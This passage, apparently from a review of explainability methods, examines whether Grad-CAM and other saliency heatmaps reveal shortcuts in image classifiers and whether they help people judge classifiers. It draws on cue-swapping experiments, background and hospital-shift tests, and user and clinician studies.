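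Conspicuous objects may appear in warm colours even when they carry no information. *Feature salience* (2026) compares classifiers of cats and dogs trained on three versions of the same data. One version has no watermarks, one has them on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, and one has them on half of each, so that the watermark doesn't help in choosing the label. The paper concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out and not on how informative it is. A warm watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the same watermark is clearly cooler in the heatmap of a network trained on the balanced version.

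### Removing or swapping the cue

The explanations predict different results when someone changes the suspected cue or tests the classifier on other images.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the cue or adding it to another image | Accuracy on images where the cue and the class don't go together |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The class score changes clearly | Falls |
| Legitimate context | The class score changes clearly | Falls, but such images are rare where people use the classifier |
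| Overlooked sign of the class | The class score changes clearly | May fall, but such images are rare everywhere |
| Fault in the map | The class score hardly changes | Stays about the same |

The first test can separate a faulty map from the other explanations, but a classifier may also show little change when a cue is removed because it has enough evidence elsewhere. Adding the cue to an image of another class helps here. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

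DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the second image's odds more. But one pair of images can't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on markers.

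### Testing groups of images

To measure that, researchers compare accuracy on images with and without the cue. In the doctor-nurse case, an overall accuracy of 82 per cent could be the same for every group. It could also be the average of 97 per cent for male doctors and female nurses and 67 per cent for an equal number of female doctors and male nurses, which would point to gender.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made such groups for backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set, the background came from another photograph of the same class, and in the other it came from a photograph of a random class. Both sets contain traces of the editing, so the difference between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. Each column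 of the table gives the range across five networks.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (%) | Trained on the nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0–96.8 | 86.7–97.6 |
| Background from the same class | 69.7–85.4 | 76.2–91.0 |
| Background from a random class | 56.1–77.6 | 54.2–78.0 |
| Difference due to the background's class (points) | 6.0–13.6 | 12.6–22.0 |
| Background only | 11.9–20.7 | 41.5–45.7 |

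Guessing among the nine classes would give 11 per cent accuracy. Without the same-class set as a control, the researchers would have blamed the background for the whole of the much larger drop from the original photographs. They also found that a network trained on the nine classes needed the background to label about 35 per cent of the images correctly. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead.

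Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on the random-background images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, so the background was useful evidence in ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use backgrounds, and may need them when the object is blurred. More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and also less likely to be misled by them.

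Later tests still find that backgrounds affect classification. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) shows a jaybird on a beach that a network labelled "sea lion", an example chosen to illustrate such errors. In *BiasFlow* (2026), a ResNet-50 scored 87.2 per cent with same-class backgrounds and 80.7 per cent with random ones.

The ResNet-50 was trained on images with planted watermarks, and its accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.6 per cent when a test changed how the watermarks appeared. A special training method raised accuracy on that test to 75.6 per cent but reduced the background difference only to 6.0 points. A group test measures reliance only on the cue that the researchers vary, so a good result for watermarks doesn't show that the model ignores backgrounds.

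A high average accuracy can also hide low accuracy in one group. *Let Samples Speak* used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With ordinary training, a small vision transformer averaged 90.8 per cent accuracy but reached only 67.1 per cent in its worst bird-and-background group. After training to remove the bias, accuracy in the worst group rose to 89.1 per cent. The highlighted region in the paper's class activation maps also moved from the background to the bird's body, consistent with the group results.

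Researchers can also vary how strongly the cue is correlated with the label in the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH and Mount Sinai (%) | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
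| 5 and 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 and 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced network looks like the worst of the five at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but it did best in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than a warm token on a heatmap that pneumonia classifiers exploit which hospital an image came from.

Images from a new hospital don't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, a classifier can use it and still do well on the new images. *Mask of Truth* reports a related problem with eye photographs. Covering different parts of the photographs gave no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection, but a network could still be using the wrong feature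 in the right region.

### Looking at many maps

One heatmap can't show whether a classifier often relies on an unexpected region or did so only for that image. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore computed maps for all the horse photographs and used a program to group those with similar patterns. The maps for the Fisher vector classifier fell into four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, the hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. A person still has to examine each group and decide whether its pattern is reasonable.

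Sorting the neural network's maps also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by eye for all 20 classes. The network took only square images, so the software had padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

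Even thousands of heatmaps may not reveal a cue that has no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data directly, using networks that each detect one suspected shortcut. If such a network can separate the images with COVID-19 from those without, the collection contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, the tests found differences in sharpness and contrast. Both affect the whole image, so a classifier could use them while its heatmap was warm on the lungs, the heart or an empty corner.

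## How well people judge classifiers from heatmaps

People who read a paper or use a finished product seldom have the access to the classifier needed to test it on groups of images, and often have only the heatmaps. To measure how much heatmaps help, researchers have given people heatmaps and tasks with known answers, such as picking the more accurate of two networks or spotting a wrong label. The results differ greatly from task to task, and some of the best-known studies did not use plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

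### Choosing between two networks

One of the most favourable results comes from the original Grad-CAM paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, with the label and one picture explaining each network's answer. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The comparison did not include plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

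Both networks had given the same right answers, so the workers' preference must have come from the pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their method can help people "place trust in a model that can generalize better". But adding Grad-CAM raised the rating by only 0.27 of a step on the scale. The other 1.00 came with Guided Backpropagation, which later failed the randomisation tests. The workers may have liked the look of VGG-16's pictures rather than correctly judged its accuracy, and one pair of networks isn't enough to tell which. That would take many pairs, including some in which the worse network has the more attractive pictures.

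A relative rating is also little help in deciding whether to trust either network. If two classifiers recognised horses by a copyright tag, people could correctly rate one as more reliable even though neither was sound. And because every predicted label in the experiment was correct, it could not show whether the pictures would have helped anyone notice a mistake.

### Spotting a wrong label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested error detection with plain Grad-CAM. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a ResNet-34's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. About half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged dog breeds. Some got no further help. Others also saw one of the following:

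- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks a set of pixels that keeps the class's probability as high as possible
- a map from a program that marks whatever stands out in a photograph, without using the classifier
- nearest neighbours, the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly

| Help besides the label and confidence | Right about ImageNet labels (%) | Right about dog breeds (%) |
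|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of what stands out | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to how well people judged the classifier, and they did about as well with a map that contained no information about it. On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM. In one example, the network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The heatmap covered the bird, as it might have for the right label, while the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dog breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and people did significantly worse with them than with no help.

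A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels from ordinary mistakes, and a third had wrong labels caused by adversarial noise. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67 per cent of the time, which makes the percentages look less impressive.

In ordinary use, most labels are right. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match their usual proportions, heatmaps looked more useful. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right on 80.79 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and people who saw only the confidence score were right on 84.79 per cent. People with any of the three kinds of map did about 6 to 8 points better than the rule. The gain also appeared with maps made without the classifier, so some of it may have come from drawing attention to the main object. On images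 of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. On average, the six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.67 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.00 per cent of the time. The lay people had scored 72.58 per cent on the same kind of images, so there is no sign that understanding Grad-CAM helped the experts use it, though the groups of experts were too small for a precise estimate.

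### Confidence in wrong predictions

Someone who recognises a bee-eater can reject the label "lorikeet" without a heatmap, so a correct answer may not show that the heatmap helped. To avoid this problem, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the predicted and true labels in *HIVE*. Each of their studies had 50 online participants, who saw plain Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of birds or images from ImageNet. In one task, they saw a single heatmap and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw heatmaps for four classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

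| | Birds (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Correct class picked from four when the network was right | 71.2 | 51.2 |
| Correct class picked from four when the network was wrong | 26.4 | 30.0 |

On bird images, people believed the network's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. They did much better at picking the correct class from four heatmaps, but only when the network was right. The researchers also asked them which of the four classes the network had chosen. When the network was wrong about a bird, people identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct class.

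Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports a conclusion already presented. Their experiment cannot show how much of this belief the heatmaps caused, because people may tend to answer "right" whatever they see, and no group did the task without an explanation. Such a group would have had nothing to judge without labels or heatmaps.

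Telling participants the true class of the ImageNet photographs slightly lowered their scores on the four-heatmap task. The researchers suggest that people who knew what the object was may have chosen the heatmap that fitted it best, which was not a good guide to the correct prediction.

Participants still valued the explanations. At the end of each study, after learning how well they had done, they said how accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. Across the project's four explanation methods, they wanted it to be 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk ones.

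### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its labels, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea to design the husky, leaf and fox tasks on which CRAFT was compared with Grad-CAM. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, they tested six kinds of map, including plain Grad-CAM, on 1,150 people. In each of the three sessions, participants studied five images and predicted the classifier's labels for seven more. Those seven came without maps, because a map can give away the label.

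A control group saw maps that were made without the classifier and showed what tends to catch the eye. On huskies and wolves, this group did slightly worse than people with no maps, so the benefit of the real maps did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

The researchers divided people's accuracy with each map by their accuracy without one, so a value above 1 means the map helped. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, the best of the six methods. On leaves it scored 1.10, which was not a statistically significant improvement, although three other methods did achieve one. On foxes it scored 0.90, and no method helped.

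Colin and colleagues suspected that the fox task was hard because a heatmap shows only a location. They measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked in each task, and found that heatmaps were less useful when those parts looked more alike. Two foxes' ears, for example, are harder to tell apart than the snow behind a wolf and the grass behind a husky. Their explanation fits the results, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also be the reason.

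### Belief projection

People tend to assume that a classifier will judge an image as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They showed 150 photographs to each of 631 online participants, who predicted which of two labels a network would choose. The network, a version of ResNet-50, was right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100.

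People without explanations predicted 85.26 per cent of the network's correct labels but only 32.54 per cent of its mistakes. This is fairly close to the pattern for a person who knew every right answer and assumed that the network did too, who would predict all of the correct labels and none of the mistakes. The more familiar the objects were, the better people predicted correct labels and the worse they predicted mistakes.

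The experiment had 15 conditions, which combined three choices:

- real names for the two classes, or just "Category A" and "Category B"
- no example images, helpful examples, or examples that varied in helpfulness
- no maps, maps in the jet colour scale, or maps that left important areas sharp and blurred the rest

The researchers dropped the three combinations with anonymous classes and no examples, because participants could only have guessed. They chose the helpful examples with Bayesian Teaching, a method that estimates which examples would lead a learner to the network's answer. To make each map, the software covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks, then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the probability of the class high. This is a different method from Grad-CAM.

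With class names, helpful examples and maps, people predicted 43.98 per cent of the network's mistakes, a gain of about 11 points, and 78.90 per cent of its correct labels, a loss of about 6 points. When the researchers analysed the parts separately, the maps helped people predict mistakes but made them worse at predicting correct labels. Helpful examples improved predictions only when the network was right. The maps may have helped people predict mistakes by showing parts of the image that made no sense as evidence, which encouraged them to consider that the network might be wrong.

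The value of this trade depends on the classifier. In the experiment, two thirds of the labels were wrong, so overall success rose from 49.83 to 55.04 per cent with explanations. If people behaved the same way with a network that was right 90 per cent of the time, their overall success would be about 80 per cent without explanations and 75 per cent with them. The explanations would raise overall success only for networks that are right less than about 64 per cent of the time. They could still be useful for a more accurate network if a missed mistake does much more harm than a false alarm.

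Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the jet and blurred maps. They did not compare jet with a better colour scale, so their result does not rule out the problems with false edges described earlier.

These results do not necessarily contradict *HIVE*, where people believed most of the wrong predictions they saw. *HIVE* had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether heatmaps made people more trusting or more suspicious. Yang and colleagues did have such a group, and found that heatmaps made people more likely to expect a mistake.

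### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

In the husky task, people worked out the role of the background from 15 labelled images, each with a map. They were looking for a rule, and it was easy to spot. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to checking a finished classifier. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before.

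Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers warned only one group of participants about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad rather than Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. Other participants saw concept scores, which show how much a class depends on named properties, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

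| What people saw | Ordinary classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Ordinary classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject a classifier with a shortcut they did not know about. Even with a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. The heatmaps helped somewhat, since the median rating for the shortcut classifier was 3 with them and 4 without. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a person who is undecided may well accept the classifier.

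Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps themselves, using hospital tags and other planted cues. They measured how closely each map resembled one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.66 when the network relied on the tag and 0.53 when it did not. For dog photographs, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

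The researchers advise people who suspect a visible shortcut to choose images that contain it and request the map for the class associated with it. A heatmap can therefore help them follow up a suspicion, but someone who has no suspicion may never pick the right images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

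### Maps people like and maps that help

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 graduates in information or communication technology whether they trusted saliency maps and tested how well they could use them. Each person saw maps from plain Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME for a ResNet-50. For each of 12 classes, they studied three images with maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network labelled correctly. They also predicted which of six other images it would label correctly.

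| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Mathematical measures on which it did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People trusted the three kinds of map equally and were equally satisfied with them. Satisfaction with Grad-CAM averaged almost 4 out of 5, although its users misjudged the network's accuracy by 18 points on average. They still estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and they made significantly fewer wrong predictions about single images than the LIME group. The study shows that Grad-CAM was the most useful of the three, but it had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM was better than having no map.

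Guided Backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures, including deletion, so anyone choosing a map by those measures would have picked one that helped people less.

The evidence on how much the heatmap overlaps with the object is more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues compared three location scores with how often people accepted correct labels. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for dog images and for Extremal Perturbation. Kim and colleagues also found almost no connection between a heatmap's location and people's confidence in the prediction.

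Kares and colleagues found that people estimated the classifier's accuracy better when more of the Grad-CAM heatmap's intensity fell inside the object's bounding box. They suggest that heatmap location may be the most useful substitute for a test with people. However, this result comes from only 12 classes, and a class with large, clear objects could easily have both well-placed heatmaps and easily guessed accuracy. The same analysis unexpectedly linked less stable heatmaps to better estimates.

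### Radiologists' outlines

Medical experts can mark where the signs of a disease are, which gives a standard for judging heatmaps. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists outlined findings on the same X-rays, to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared these outlines, and the maps from seven methods, with the first two radiologists' outlines.

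Plain Grad-CAM on a set of 30 DenseNet-121 networks generally did best of the methods, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists. Its warmest point fell inside the outline 29.4 per cent less often on average than the point the radiologists had picked. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2 per cent worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from a map with a coarse grid. Grad-CAM overlapped the outlines better than the second group did for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and areas of lung filled with fluid or other material.

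For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the location of the heatmap was a poor guide to the networks' accuracy. The networks detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the warmest point fell on one only 35.7 per cent of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that poor location may be caused by either the network or the map. They also found that heatmaps were better placed when the networks were more confident, so a well-placed heatmap is some evidence of a confident prediction, although the software could display the confidence directly.

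### Heatmaps in diagnosis

Some medical papers report clinicians' ratings of heatmaps. In *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a classifier of chest X-rays, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. Clinicians might have rated the heatmaps of its mistakes just as highly, in which case the ratings would not help to recognise a mistake.

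A better test is whether doctors make more accurate diagnoses with heatmaps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with plain Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about 25 per cent less time. But they had already studied every image by the time they saw its heatmap, which may itself have made them faster and more accurate. A fair comparison would show the heatmaps on the first reading for half of the images. The heatmaps also missed or barely marked only about three to five lesions, so the radiologists saw few misleading heatmaps.

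The order of the readings causes a similar difficulty in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. Six intensive care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then immediately looked at it again with the software's heatmap and recorded a final diagnosis. This design shows which diagnoses changed, but some might have changed after a second look even without the heatmap.

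Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy even without a heatmap. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

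A heatmap might protect doctors from such advice by showing a strange reason for it, or make the advice more persuasive by pointing to a plausible spot. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice with and without a heatmap. Among the experiments with plain Grad-CAM, the dog-breed experiment comes closest to this comparison. In it, lay people had to reject labels caused by adversarial noise. They caught the most mistakes when they saw only the confidence score, and adding a heatmap tended to make them accept the wrong breed.
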